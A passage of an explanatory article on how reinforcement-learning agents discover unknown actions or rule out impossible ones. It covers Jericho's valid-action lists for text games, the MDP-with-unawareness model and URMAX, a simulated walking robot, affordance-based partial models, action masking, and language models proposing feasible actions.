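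Jericho seems to keep only one wording for each effect. Its reference manual, *Frotz Environment*, describes the list as a set of "unique" actions. In the record of Zork, the command for taking the elvish sword of great antiquity is "take antiquity" at one moment and "take elvish" at the next, but the two never appear together. If a player can use several wordings, a random guess is somewhat more likely to succeed than calculated above.

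### Why this would not work in a kitchen

To save a game, Jericho copies the game's memory, its place in the program and the state of its random-number generator. In Microsoft's example, the player enters the command "attack troll" and misses, and the troll "neatly removes your head". Jericho then restores the copy, and the player can try something else.

Testing 23,700 actions from the same starting point requires returning to that point before each one, which is possible only in a simulation or an environment where actions are very easy to undo. A robot in a kitchen, for example, cannot restore a glass it has dropped and broken. Without a way to return, each successful action changes the situation, and the agent ends up with a list of actions that were possible at different times. A kitchen also has no object tree, so the robot has to judge from its cameras and other sensors whether an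 action changed anything.

Jericho also supplies the action templates, which come from the game's code. The procedure only has to find out which of these known kinds of action work at the moment. It doesn't have to discover, for example, that putting one thing in another is a kind of action. Someone facing an unfamiliar machine often has to discover both what kinds of action there are and which ones currently work.

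Jericho misses actions that change only a game's global variables, which are values stored outside the object tree. Hausknecht and colleagues say this is rare, but Hendrycks and colleagues call Jericho's version of the tree "incomplete and sometimes incorrect", and they modified the source code of their own games to get a complete one. Jericho can also count a useless command as valid, because a thief wanders around Zork and changes the tree if he moves during the test. Jericho can deal with this by disconnecting the thief from the tree before making the comparison.

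The definition of a valid action can also exclude useful commands. The command "inventory" tells players what they are carrying but usually changes nothing in the game's world. An agent that tried only valid actions could therefore miss useful ways of gathering information. In their experiments, Hausknecht and colleagues avoided this problem by issuing "look" and "inventory" for the learning agents at every step and then restoring the game, so the agents got the information without using a turn.

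### The comparison of 2019

Hausknecht and colleagues' comparison on 32 games, mentioned earlier, also included a fourth agent, NAIL. Agents that use language models to propose commands have since done better, but the comparison is still useful because its agents had very different amounts of help in finding their actions.

| Agent | Where its commands came from | Average score (% of maximum) | Score in Zork (out of 350) |
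|---|---|---|---|
| DRRN | Jericho's list of valid actions | 10.7 | 32.6 |
| TDQN | Templates filled from the game's whole vocabulary | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| NAIL | Handwritten rules and the game's text | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| Random agent | Eleven stock commands | 1.8 | 0 |

The Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN) takes as input the description of the situation and the text of each valid action, so it never has to evaluate a command that would do nothing. It estimates how much future reward each action will bring and is more likely to choose actions with higher estimates. In the dark cellar, it gave "turn on lantern" its highest estimate, 7.35, and "exit leaflet" its lowest, −14.25.

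TDQN, or Template-DQN, has to build its own commands. Estimating a separate value for each of Zork's 115 million candidates is impractical, so it estimates one for each template, one for each word in the first blank and one for each word in the second, a total of 237 + 697 + 697 = 1,631 estimates. It then combines the template and words with the highest values. Because it chooses the words without regard to the template, it can produce invalid actions such as "take north", when "take" is the best template and "north" the best word.

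TDQN also used Jericho's list during training. Besides learning from rewards, it learned to favour the templates and words that appeared in the valid actions for each state. Hausknecht and colleagues added this training because the full set of candidates was too large to explore without guidance. TDQN trained for a million steps per game, so it could have tried less than 1% of Zork's candidates even if it had never repeated one. It could also try invalid commands without using up its steps, because only valid ones counted towards the limit of 100 steps in each attempt at a game.

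NAIL ("Navigate, Acquire, Interact and Learn") had none of these advantages. It played each game once, without training on it first, and was limited to 1,000 commands. On entering a room, it types "take all", then types "examine" followed by each noun phrase in the description. If the game recognises the object, NAIL pairs it with 561 verbs and also tries ten templates that take two objects. Five objects give 561 × 5 + 10 × 5 × 4 = 3,005 candidates, three times the limit for the whole game. NAIL therefore uses phrases from web page titles to estimate how likely each candidate's wording is, and tries the most likely first.

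Without access to the object tree, NAIL has to judge from the game's reply whether a command worked. Hausknecht, Loynd and colleagues trained a classifier for this on 2,042 game replies, 1,337 of them to successful commands. The classifier gives "The grating opens" a 99.98% chance of indicating success and "You can't go that way" a 0% chance. It is less reliable with unusual replies, giving "Even with a lamp, you would not chance these stairs in the darkness" a 64% chance. This method is less accurate than inspecting the game's memory, but it is closer to what an agent could do in an environment whose internal state it cannot read.

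NAIL's designers added its rules one at a time and measured the average score on 56 games to see which rules mattered. Moving between rooms brought the score to 1.2%, and taking everything raised it to 1.6%. Examining objects raised it to 2.6%, and trying the ranked commands on them raised it to 3.5%. The designers had used these same games to develop NAIL, so it may score lower on new ones.

Atkinson and colleagues tested NAIL on 20 games its designers had not seen. With 1,000 commands per game, it averaged 2.56% of the maximum score. A random agent with eight stock commands, including "north", "take all" and "yes", averaged 1.66%, more than any of the three agents entered in earlier years. These commands work in many games, and the earlier agents may have wasted turns on larger vocabularies. One of them, Golovin, built its commands from 250,000 phrases its designers had collected from walkthroughs,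 tutorials and other texts. It averaged 1.45% with 1,000 commands per game and 1.44% with 10,000.

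## A mathematical model of an agent that does not know all its actions

An agent that has searched for a long time without finding a new action has to decide whether to keep looking. Halpern and colleagues worked out mathematically when further searching is worthwhile. Their model, the MDP with unawareness (MDPU), extends the Markov decision process (MDP) to an agent that knows some of its actions, knows that there may be others, and can spend time looking for them.

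An agent that never suspected it was missing anything would not need the extension, because it could treat the actions it knew as the complete list. Unknown states cause little trouble, because the agent comes across them by taking actions it already knows, and standard methods can deal with them.

### The explore action

An MDPU contains an ordinary MDP, with all the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards that exist. At the start, the agent knows only some of the states and, in each of these, only some of the actions. In every state it can also take an extra action, a₀, called "explore". Exploring leaves the environment unchanged but may reveal an unknown action. The agent can then take the new action and learn its effects from experience.

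The agent gets a reward of R⁺ when exploring leads it to discover something and R⁻ when it does not. In chess, for example, exploring means thinking about the position. A player who finds a good move often gets a thrill, while one who finds nothing has lost valuable time.

The explore action stands for whatever the agent does to search, such as pressing keys at random or working through a list. The model leaves out how the agent comes up with candidates and describes the search only by the discovery probability D(j, t). This is the probability that the next attempt reveals a new action when j actions remain undiscovered in the current state and t − 1 attempts have already failed. For example, D(1, 10) is the chance of finding a single missing action on the tenth attempt, after nine failures. Halpern and colleagues assume that D never falls as j rises, since finding something should be easier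 when there is more to find.

Whether D rises or falls with t depends on the search, and they give three examples:

- **Finding a button.** Someone looking for the on/off button on a new iPhone has a limited surface to check, so every failure raises the chance of success on the next attempt. With 20 places to press and no repeats, the chance is 1/20 at first, then 1/19, and reaches 1 on the twentieth attempt.
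- **Finding a proof.** A mathematician who keeps failing grows discouraged and comes to believe that no proof exists, so D falls. This reason doesn't quite fit the definition, because D(1, t) already assumes that there is something to find. A better reason might be that people try their most promising ideas first.
- **Testing at random.** If the agent picks candidates at random and may repeat itself, D stays the same. With one valid command among the 98 million candidates of a typical text game, it is 1 in 98 million every time.

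### A search that may never succeed

Halpern and colleagues illustrate the worst case with an environment that has one state and two actions. The agent knows the action that pays r₁ each time. It also knows that exactly one other action exists and that this action pays a larger amount, r₂. It lacks only the action itself. Exploring costs nothing, and the discovery probability is

D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)²,

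which is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The chance that all of the first t attempts fail is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²).

Since 1 − 1/n² = (n − 1)/n × (n + 1)/n, this equals

(1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × (3/4 × 5/4) × … × (t/(t + 1) × (t + 2)/(t + 1)).

Here 3/2 cancels 2/3, 4/3 cancels 3/4, and so on, until only the first and last terms remain:

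chance of t failures = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

The probability that the agent misses the better action is 75% after one attempt, 54.5% after ten and 50.05% after a thousand. It stays above 50% however long the agent searches. If r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 10, no strategy can have an expected reward above 5.5 per step, while an agent that knew both actions would get 10.

Knowing the value of the missing action does not help the agent find it. Similarly, a mathematician may know exactly how valuable a proof of a famous conjecture would be and still not find one.

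### When searching longer is enough

The general result depends on the infinite sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …, which is about 0.645 in the example. Halpern and colleagues proved that if this sum is finite and no single D(1, t) equals 1, then there is some fixed shortfall from the best possible reward that no algorithm can be sure of avoiding in every environment that fits what the agent knows.

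The proof requires at least two states, at least one undiscovered action, and a possible reward higher than the known actions can earn. In an environment with only one state and j undiscovered actions, the sum of D(j, t) has to be finite instead. The result holds even if the agent knows all the states, the number of actions, the highest possible reward, and everything about the actions it already has.

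If the sum is infinite, the agent can learn to play near-optimally. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its average reward per step comes within a small margin ε of the best achievable. The researcher chooses δ and ε.

The sum matters because 1 − D is never larger than e^(−D). The chance of failing M times in a row is therefore at most

e^−(D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(1, M)),

which shrinks towards zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, some chance remains that the search will fail forever. This can happen to a very persistent agent. A program that types only commands of up to four words will never find a five-word command, even if it runs for a century.

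How long learning takes depends on how fast the sum grows. If it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, the agent can learn in polynomial time, meaning the time is bounded by a fixed power of quantities such as the number of states and 1/δ. If it grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm, the time is exponential in 1/δ. The table applies this to four searches for a single missing action.

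| Discovery probability | Chance of having missed the action after t attempts | Attempts until this chance is 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)) | never | never | never |
| Sum grows like ln(ln t) | 1/(1 + ln(t + 1)) | 8,100 | 178 million | 10⁴³ |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(t + 1) | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| Constant, 1 in 98 million | (1 − 1/98 million)ᵗ | 226 million | 294 million | 451 million |

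The second search takes exponential time and becomes infeasible when the risk is reduced from 5% to 1%. The fourth takes polynomial time, but at a 5% risk it needs more attempts than the second.

### How URMAX learns

URMAX, the algorithm that achieves near-optimal play, builds on RMAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) designed for agents that know all their actions but not what those actions do. An RMAX agent first assumes that every action in every state gives the highest possible reward. It then follows the best policy under this assumption, which leads it to actions it has not tried enough. Once it has taken an action in some state a set number of times, K₁, it replaces its assumption about that action in that state with the results it has observed. The agent therefore either gets a high reward or learns that one of its assumptions was wrong.

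URMAX treats exploring as one more action of this kind. Exploring in a state looks attractive until the agent has done it K₀ times there. URMAX then sets its reward to minus infinity, so that the agent stops. K₀ is the smallest number M for which

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(1, M) ≥ ln(4N/δ),

where N is the number of states. By the inequality above, the chance that K₀ attempts miss an action that is there to be found is then at most δ/(4N) in one state, and at most δ/4 across all N states. Most of the remaining allowance covers errors in what the agent learns about the effects of its actions.

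The formula uses D(1, t) because the agent doesn't know how many actions remain undiscovered, and finding a new one is hardest when only one is left. K₀ attempts are enough to find one new action, but Halpern and colleagues treat them as enough to find all of them. To find them all, the agent would have to restart its count after each discovery. This would multiply the number of attempts by roughly the number of actions, so the time needed would still be polynomial.

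URMAX must also work without being given the number of states, the number of actions, the highest reward, or how long a good policy needs before its average reward settles. It starts with low guesses for all four. If the agent finds more actions than guessed, for example, URMAX abandons the run. Otherwise the agent follows the policy it has learned for long enough to make up for the time it will lose on the next round of exploring. In either case, URMAX then raises every guess by one and starts again. It repeats this forever because it has no way to detect when the guesses are high enough. The agent therefore keeps searching for new actions, but spends most of its time using the ones it has already found.

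The guarantee relies on the assumption that more undiscovered actions never make the search harder. Halpern and colleagues show what can go wrong without it, using D(j, t) = 1/(t + j). The chance of t failures in a row is then j/(t + j). An agent that knows there are at most 100 hidden actions can stop after 1,900 failures, because that many failures would happen at most 5% of the time if any hidden actions existed. Without such a limit it can never stop safely, because 17,100 hidden actions, for example, would produce 1,900 failures in a row 90% of the time. Halpern and colleagues think it would be strange for extra actions to make discovery harder, but extra functions on a phone might do so if they bury each function deeper in the menus.

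### What "polynomial" hides

When an agent tests n candidates at random, D(1, t) is 1/n and the formula becomes

K₀ = n × ln(4N/δ).

For 98 million candidates, one state and δ = 0.05, this gives 98 million × ln 80 ≈ 430 million attempts, or nearly 14 years at one per second. With 100 states, K₀ rises to about 880 million attempts per state, or 88 billion in total.

This counts as polynomial time because K₀ is proportional to n. But n grows exponentially with the length of a command, because each additional word multiplies it by several hundred. Halpern and colleagues point out that an agent could learn to fly a helicopter in polynomial time by testing combinations of controls at random, if the designer first reduces the controls to a finite number of settings. The same argument applies to any finite list, including the 240 billion four-word strings in a text game. It proves that the search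 will succeed, but the search may still take too long to be practical.

The agent needs most of the 430 million attempts to make sure it has not missed any valid commands, since finding the first one takes far fewer. For an agent that never repeats a candidate, K₀ is about 97 million, or 79 of every 80 candidates.

The number of times the agent must try each known action, K₁, can be even larger. It is at least (4 × N × T × R / ε)³, where T is the time a good policy needs to settle and R is the highest reward. With 10 states, 10 steps, a highest reward of 1 and a margin of 0.1, this is 4,000³, or 64 billion tries of every action in every state. These numbers cover the worst case, and a usable program has to make far fewer tries and give up the guarantee.

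### Where the discovery probability comes from

URMAX needs D as an input, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment will seldom know it. Software testers have a similar problem when they feed random inputs to a program and want to know how much of its behaviour they have yet to see. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, also uses the term "discovery probability", for the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of behaviour. The paper recommends an estimate that statisticians call Good-Turing:

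discovery probability ≈ (kinds of behaviour seen exactly once) / (number of inputs tried).

Suppose an agent has typed 10,000 random commands and seen 30 different effects, six of them only once. The estimated probability that the next random command will produce a new effect is 6/10,000, or 0.06%. The more effects the agent has seen only once, the more equally rare ones it has probably missed.

The estimate assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same set of candidates, so it doesn't suit an agent that avoids repeats or tries its best ideas first. *NOVA* (2026), which studies the limits of using AI to discover knowledge, distinguishes the chance that the next sample is new from the chance that it is both new and valid. The agent needs to estimate the second. In a text game, for example, nearly every random command is new, but hardly any are valid.

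The agent could not determine whether the infinite sum diverges even if it knew the present discovery probability exactly. A probability that has held steady for a million attempts may stay the same, or it may start falling like 1/t². To know which, the agent must know something about the space it is searching, for instance that it is finite and that the search will eventually cover all of it.

### Exploring without consequences

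The model also assumes that exploring doesn't change the state. This is true of thinking about a chess position, and of Hou and colleagues' byte-generating program, YamRL, when the environment rejects a candidate. But the environment immediately carries out any candidate it accepts, so YamRL cannot discover an action without also taking it.

Böhme gives the example of a calculator, where typing "1+1" twice produces "1+11+1" because the second attempt starts from the state the first one left. Böhme suggests restoring the whole state of the program and the machine before every test, much as Jericho does with text games. A physical environment can't be restored this way. The MDPU model allows a failed attempt to reduce the agent's reward, but not to break anything the agent will need later.

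Finally, the model assumes that the agent recognises a new action when the explore action reveals one. A real agent sees only what happens after it tries something, and it may misjudge the result. Böhme notes that an automatic tester can trigger a security attack without recognising it as one. If an agent recognises only half of the valid actions it tries, D is half as large and a random search takes twice as long. False alarms may be a bigger problem. A test that wrongly accepts one useless command in 10,000 would accept about 9,800 of the 98 million candidates, compared with perhaps 100 that are valid. URMAX would then study each accepted command at length.

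### A humanoid robot learns to walk

*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020; first presented in 2016) applies the model to a robot that had to find its own way of walking. In the paper, an action is useful if it changes the robot's state without destroying the robot or making it lose control, which for walking means moving without falling over. The robot learns which actions are useful by simulating them, so it can explore almost without consequences.

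The simulation used DARwIn-OP, a humanoid robot about 45 cm tall with 20 joint motors. The robot stood at the centre of a round arena 5 metres in radius, and its reward for each action was the distance it gained from the centre. An action was a series of four postures that together lasted about half a second. Only six joints in the legs and ankles varied, each with three positions, which gives 3⁶ = 729 postures and 729⁴ ≈ 282 billion candidate actions.

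The designer doesn't know in advance how finely to divide positions and time. A driver can take a gentle bend with roughly timed movements of the wheel, but needs precise timing to drift round a sharp corner. Rong and colleagues proved that an agent can run URMAX on finer and finer divisions and eventually find a near-optimal policy. The time this takes depends on the total number of candidates if the agent tests them by brute force, but on the number of useful actions if a teacher guarantees that every attempt has at least some fixed chance of success. With a guaranteed chance of 1%, one state and δ = 0.05, K₀ is only 439.

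In the experiment, the robot had three 24-hour runs. It searched at random in two of them and received hints from a person before the other. The hints were the directions in which certain joints move when people walk, a ready-made action for standing up, and the advice that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too.

| Run | Candidate actions | Useful actions found | Best average gain per action |
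|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, two positions per joint | 16.8 million | 131 | 4.3 cm |
| Random search, three positions per joint | 282 billion | 89 | 6.8 cm |
| Hints, ten positions for the ankles | 6.6 trillion | 180 | 8.4 cm |

The robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge of the arena without falling, and the best was walking backwards. Rong and colleagues give its speed as 0.084 metres per second. A gain of 8.4 cm per half-second action would make it about twice as fast, but that is still only half the 0.341 metres per second that other researchers achieved with the same model of robot. A program that strung movements together at random for 24 hours never got further than 34 cm before falling. Another program, which looked for useful actions and repeated each one, found a single stable way of walking, at about 0.006 metres per second.

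The experiment shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence about what helped. Rong and colleagues ran each version only once, and the run with hints also used finer ankle positions, which the person had recommended because ankle positions determine whether the robot falls. They report that bad hints made the robot do worse than random search. They also say that a finer division increased the speed and the number of useful actions, but in the two random searches the number of useful actions fell from 131 to 89.

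Useful actions must also have been fairly common. About 174,000 half-second actions fit into a day of real time. If the simulator ran a thousand times faster and only tested random candidates, it would have covered 0.06% of the 282 billion candidates in a day. For such a sample to include 89 useful actions, there would have to be more than 140,000 in total. The robot had to find only a few of these, which is much easier than finding the one command that uncovers a trapdoor.

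### Later work on unawareness

Some later research studies unknown states rather than unknown actions. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reaches states it did not know existed. The agent gives each new state the average value of the states it knows, then learns from there. The paper proves that such an agent learns about as efficiently as the best algorithms that know all the states from the start. However, the agent's list of actions is fixed, and the proof assumes that unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known one. An agent that assumed the same about unknown actions would have little reason to look for them.

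Economists have studied when looking for more options is worthwhile. In *Optimal Search and Discovery* (2019), a shopper can buy a product, inspect one more closely, or discover further products. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that knows its understanding may be incomplete and places a subjective value on learning something it could not have foreseen. Such a value could give an agent a reason to explore when it has no estimate of how likely a discovery is, but someone would still have to set that value.

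*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) replaces random exploration with an expert who watches the agent and mostly lets it learn by itself. If the agent has been doing badly for a while, the expert tells it that another action would have been better at the last step. The agent adds that action to its list if it didn't already know about it.

Advice can also reveal features of the environment that the agent didn't know about. Suppose the expert recommends fetching an umbrella on only one of two occasions that look identical to the agent. The agent asks what the difference was and learns that rain exists. Innes and Lascarides proved that, under certain conditions, the agent's performance eventually falls short of the best possible by no more than the expert tolerates, however little the agent knew at the start.

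The tests used a robot that fetches coffee and a larger factory problem with 14 actions and 774,144 state-action combinations. The factory agent knew only four of the actions at first, but it learned to behave optimally. It learned faster when it kept its existing knowledge after each discovery than when it started over.

At first, the coffee robot knew only how to move. With a more tolerant expert, it learned to buy and deliver coffee but never found out that it could fetch an umbrella, because staying dry added too little to its reward for the expert to interrupt. The method also requires an expert who knows every action and is never wrong, so it can help an agent in an unfamiliar environment only if someone else already knows that environment.

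## A mathematical model of removing impossible actions from a known list

URMAX, the algorithm of Halpern and colleagues, starts with too few actions and looks for more, whereas Khetarpal and colleagues consider an agent that has the complete list and could save effort by ignoring part of it. For example, an agent standing against a wall doesn't need to consider walking into it. They define which actions the agent can ignore in each state and examine how much reward it may lose by doing so.

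### Intents and affordances on a small grid

An intent is the desired outcome of an action. Formally, it assigns to each state the probabilities of the next states that the action should produce. To check whether an action achieves its intent, Khetarpal and colleagues compare these with the true probabilities:

d = ½ Σ | I(s′) − P(s′ | s, a) |,

where I(s′) is the intended probability of reaching state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The distance d is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. An action is an affordance in a particular state if d is no larger than a threshold that the researcher chooses. Gibson's relation between an animal and its surroundings thus becomes a set of state-action pairs.

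An agent that can move up, down, left or right on a 3 × 3 grid has 9 × 4 = 36 state-action pairs. The intent of "left" is to end up one cell to the left. From the centre cell the agent does so, and d = 0. In the left column it hits the outer wall and stays where it is, so d = 1. Each of the four walls blocks one action in three cells, so the intent is not met in 12 pairs, and the other 24 are affordances.

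Suppose the floor is slippery, so that each move works 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Away from the walls, d = ½ (|1 − 0.8| + |0 − 0.2|) = 0.2. Any threshold of at least 0.2 but less than 1 selects the same 24 pairs. A threshold of 0.1 would select none, leaving the agent with no available actions.

A partial model predicts the results of these 24 pairs only. When the agent plans with it, it treats the other 12 as impossible.

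### What a shorter list can cost

Khetarpal and colleagues first consider an agent that plans as though every action achieved its intent. In any state, the value of its policy falls short of the best possible by at most

2εγR / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and R is the highest possible reward. The theorem measures the mismatch between intent and reality as the sum of the differences, which is twice the distance d, and ε is the largest mismatch over all pairs. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound is 180ε. No policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.056, which means that every move must fail less than 2.8% of the time.

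ε covers all pairs, including those that the partial model omits. A single move into a wall has a mismatch of 2, which raises the bound to a useless 360. Counting only the remaining pairs would give a much smaller number, but it would not always be a valid bound. Suppose one wall has a button, and the agent earns 1 each time it bumps into the button. The bump doesn't move the agent, so it fails its intent and the partial model omits it. If the floor isn't slippery, all the remaining moves match their intents perfectly. But if an agent next to the button plans with this model, it will miss out on the full 10.

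Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2023) proved in *Efficient Learning of High Level Plans from Play* that if the best policy for the full problem uses only actions that remain on the shortened list, then the best policy for the shortened problem is also best for the full one. This is because any policy limited to the remaining actions has the same effects and earns the same rewards in both problems.

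### When data is scarce

An agent that has to estimate the transition probabilities from experience has another reason to shorten its list. For this case, Khetarpal and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

2R / (1 − γ)² × [ 2γε + √( ln(2 × pairs × policies / δ) / 2n ) ].

Here "pairs" is the number of state-action pairs in the partial model, "policies" is the number of policies that could be best given those pairs, and n is the number of observations of each pair. The first term in the brackets comes from intents that don't match reality, and the second from too little data.

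On the 3 × 3 grid, an agent with all 36 pairs can choose among 4⁹ = 262,144 policies. With the partial model, it has two moves in each corner, three at each edge and four in the centre, which gives 2⁴ × 3⁴ × 4 = 5,184 policies. If the first term is zero and δ is 0.05, limiting the loss to 1 takes about 395,000 observations per pair with the full list and 308,000 with the short one. These are worst-case figures, far more than an agent would need on such a grid. Cutting the number of policies 50-fold reduces the number of observations required by only 22%, because that requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of policies.

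As n grows, the second term shrinks and there is less to gain from removing actions. Khetarpal and colleagues tested this on a 19 × 19 grid with obstacles, where the chance that a move worked varied from cell to cell. The agent learned from 25 to 200 sequences of ten random moves. With 25 sequences, it had 250 observations for up to 1,444 pairs, so it had never tried most of them. With this little data, it planned best with a list of intermediate length. A very short list left out moves it needed, and a long one contained too many moves whose effects it had estimated badly. With more data, longer lists worked better.

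Shorter lists also made planning faster. On grids from 7 to 25 cells wide, the difference was clearest above a width of about 15. The number of removed pairs can't explain all of the speedup, because in an open room 25 cells wide, moves into the walls make up only 100 of the 2,500 pairs. Much of the speedup there probably came from planning with intents, which predict one outcome for each move, whereas the real moves failed half the time and then led to a random neighbouring cell.

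### Learning which actions achieve their intents

In those experiments, the researchers computed the affordances from the true probabilities. In another experiment, the agent learned them in a square box divided by a wall. It could move any distance up to 0.5 in any direction, with some random error. The four intents were to move right, left, up and down. After each move, a function written by the researchers checked which intents the move had achieved. The researchers used these results to train a small neural network to predict whether a given move from a given position would achieve each intent. After 2,000 updates, it correctly predicted that a move to the right would fail if the agent started just left of a wall.

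The agent then trained a partial model only on moves that the network predicted would achieve some intent. For comparison, Khetarpal and colleagues trained an ordinary model on all the moves. For a leftward move of 0.2, two of the five ordinary models made wrong predictions, while all five partial models were almost perfect. For a leftward move of 0.75, longer than any in training, only one of the five ordinary models predicted well, while all the partial models gave reasonable results. When the move led into the wall, the ordinary models predicted that the agent would pass through it, whereas the agent with the partial model had already ruled that move out.

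The partial model's task is easier because it only has to learn that the agent moves as far as it tries to. The ordinary model also has to learn where this stops being true. In a further test, the models received the size of the move but not the agent's position. The partial model's average error was 0.038, and the ordinary model's was 0.065.

### Actions that take several steps

*Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to multi-step actions, such as driving to a particular place. An intent describes the whole route or, more simply, where it should end. If each action lasts five steps, a discount factor of 0.9 per step becomes 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 per decision. The agent makes fewer decisions over which errors can add up, although more reward depends on each decision.

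The test used a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid that had to collect a passenger and drop them at one of four stops. The taxi had 75 multi-step actions: going to, picking up at or dropping off at each of the 25 squares. With 500 states, there were 37,500 state-action pairs. Removing the actions that only drove somewhere left 25,000 pairs and made no significant difference. Keeping only pick-ups and drop-offs at the four stops left 4,000, and the taxi then needed much less data to learn a good model. The taxi also learned its own list from intents that the researchers had defined, which had only 2,000 pairs and also worked well.

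When the taxi learned its model from all the pairs and used a short list only for planning, its success rate did not improve, so the benefit came from better predictions rather than from comparing fewer actions. A taxi can drive to any square, so the short list also left out actions that were possible but not useful for this job.

In *The Paradox of Choice*, Nica, Khetarpal and Precup (2022) describe an agent that learns while acting, without a model of the environment, which multi-step actions deserve attention. They identify settings in which the agent learns faster and performs better with fewer but more meaningful choices.

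### Masks, rejections and play

A program that already has the rules of a game can block illegal actions, a method called masking. The agent's neural network gives each action a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example in which four actions have equal scores, so each has a probability of 25%. If one is illegal, the program replaces its score with −100 million. Its probability drops to almost zero, and the other three rise to 33% each. Masking matters most when the list of actions is very long, as in the video game Dota 2, which has 1,837,080 actions.

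Huang and Ontañón compared masking illegal actions with penalizing the agent for them in a simple strategy game about harvesting resources. To give an order, the agent had to select a square with one of its units on it. A random selection was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% on the largest. With invalid selections masked, agents scored 40 points on every map. Agents given a penalty of 0.01 also scored 40 on the smallest map, but on the three larger maps no penalty size produced an average above 1 point. With a penalty of 1, agents learned to avoid invalid selections but scored nothing even on the smallest map.

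When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average fell to 33.5 points on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. The agents had learned to choose well among valid actions but had not fully learned which actions were valid.

Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, used rejections instead of rules. Their agent played Zork with one network that estimated future rewards and another that predicted which commands the game would reject. The second network learned from the game's own feedback: a flag for commands that the game could not interpret, and replies such as "you cannot take that". The agent removed a command only if

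predicted rejection − margin of error > 0.6.

The margin is wide when the agent has little experience of a command in similar situations, so the agent keeps new commands on the list until it has good evidence against them. Zahavy and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the network's predictions, the agent never removes a valid command, with high probability.

In one part of the game, the agent had 215 commands, 15 necessary ones and 200 for taking various objects. It did about as well as an agent that had only 35 relevant commands, and clearly better than one that could not remove any commands. In the full game, its best scores averaged 39 points with 131 commands and 16 points with 1,227. The researchers took the 131 commands from a tutorial on solving the game, so the list contained everything the agent needed.

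A robot is usually not told when an action is impossible, but it can learn from watching what people do. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019) defines play as the deliberate behaviour of a person who operates a robot out of curiosity, for example to put a ball in a cup. Such a person seldom tries to pull open a sliding door, so most of the recorded actions are feasible. Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained a network on such records to predict which of ten movements an operator would choose in each situation. Their robot then ignored every movement with a predicted probability of 1% or less.

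The robot had to move a block around a desk with drawers and a sliding door. It learned about as fast as the best competing methods on tasks that took an expert planner 14 movements on average, and faster than all of them on tasks that took 23. The researchers estimate that people could record enough play in about an hour and a half, but the experiments used a script that checked which movements would work in each situation, which is close to labelling the valid actions. People might neglect a movement that is possible but dull, and the robot would then treat it as impossible. A version that made unlikely movements rare instead of removing them could recover from such gaps, but it learned more slowly.

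### Asking a language model what is possible

Khetarpal and Doina Precup, who worked on the 2020 theory, have since helped develop methods that get this knowledge from language models. *Cracking the Code of Action* (Cherif, Kondrup and colleagues, 2025) used a model that processes both images and text to write programs for agents on simple web pages. The agent had four kinds of mouse action and 1,024 screen positions, or 4,096 actions. The model looked at sample screenshots, proposed intents such as "click on a tab", and cut out pictures of the tabs. It then wrote a program that searched each new screenshot for similar pictures and masked all actions except those on the matches.

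Early in training, at 1,000 steps, the agent learned over ten times more efficiently with these programs than without them. On a task that involved clicking two buttons in order, its success rate rose from 3% to 16%, and to 24% with a program written for a similar page. The researchers still had to label the correct actions in five screenshots per task to select the best program. If a program overlooks a button the task requires, the agent can never click it.

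*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* remedies such omissions by giving the omitted actions a small share of the probability. Suppose only one sequence of six actions solves a task. A random search needs 100⁶, or a trillion, attempts on average if it chooses among 100 actions, but only 5⁶ = 15,625 if it chooses from a short list of five. If one of the required actions is missing from the list, the search never succeeds. When the omitted actions get a 10% share, the search needs about 29,400 attempts if all six steps are on the list, and about 5 million if one is not. An adaptive version works without anyone choosing the share. For a task of L steps, it needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as the best share would, or about 41 times as many in this example.

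The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A language model listed the possible actions and predicted their results. With three blocks, the robot finished in five steps on average using this list, but never finished within the ten-step limit when it considered all actions. With a correct list from a program, it needed two steps and about 16 calls to the language model, compared with 43 calls when the model made the list. With seven blocks, the average reward was 0.21 with the model's list and −0.84 without it. Each result comes from only four runs.

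### Actions that nobody listed

In all these studies, someone supplied the complete list of actions, whether four directions, ten robot movements or 4,096 mouse actions. Even the remedy for omissions only restores actions from that list. The theory also requires intents, which Khetarpal and colleagues acknowledge someone has to specify in advance. The 2021 paper suggests alternating between learning intents and learning affordances, but does not test this. In the block experiments, the researchers wrote the intents into the prompt, for example that a block is movable only if nothing is on top of it. Cherif and colleagues' model generated its own intents, but only for actions already available with the mouse.

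The theory therefore explains the value of knowing affordances better than it explains how to find new actions. Applying it can even make a discovery less likely. If the divided box had a button in its wall, the researchers' function, which checks only whether the agent has moved, would count every press as a failure. The agent would learn to rule out pressing the button, even though the movement was on its list from the start.

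## Using knowledge of language to propose actions in text games

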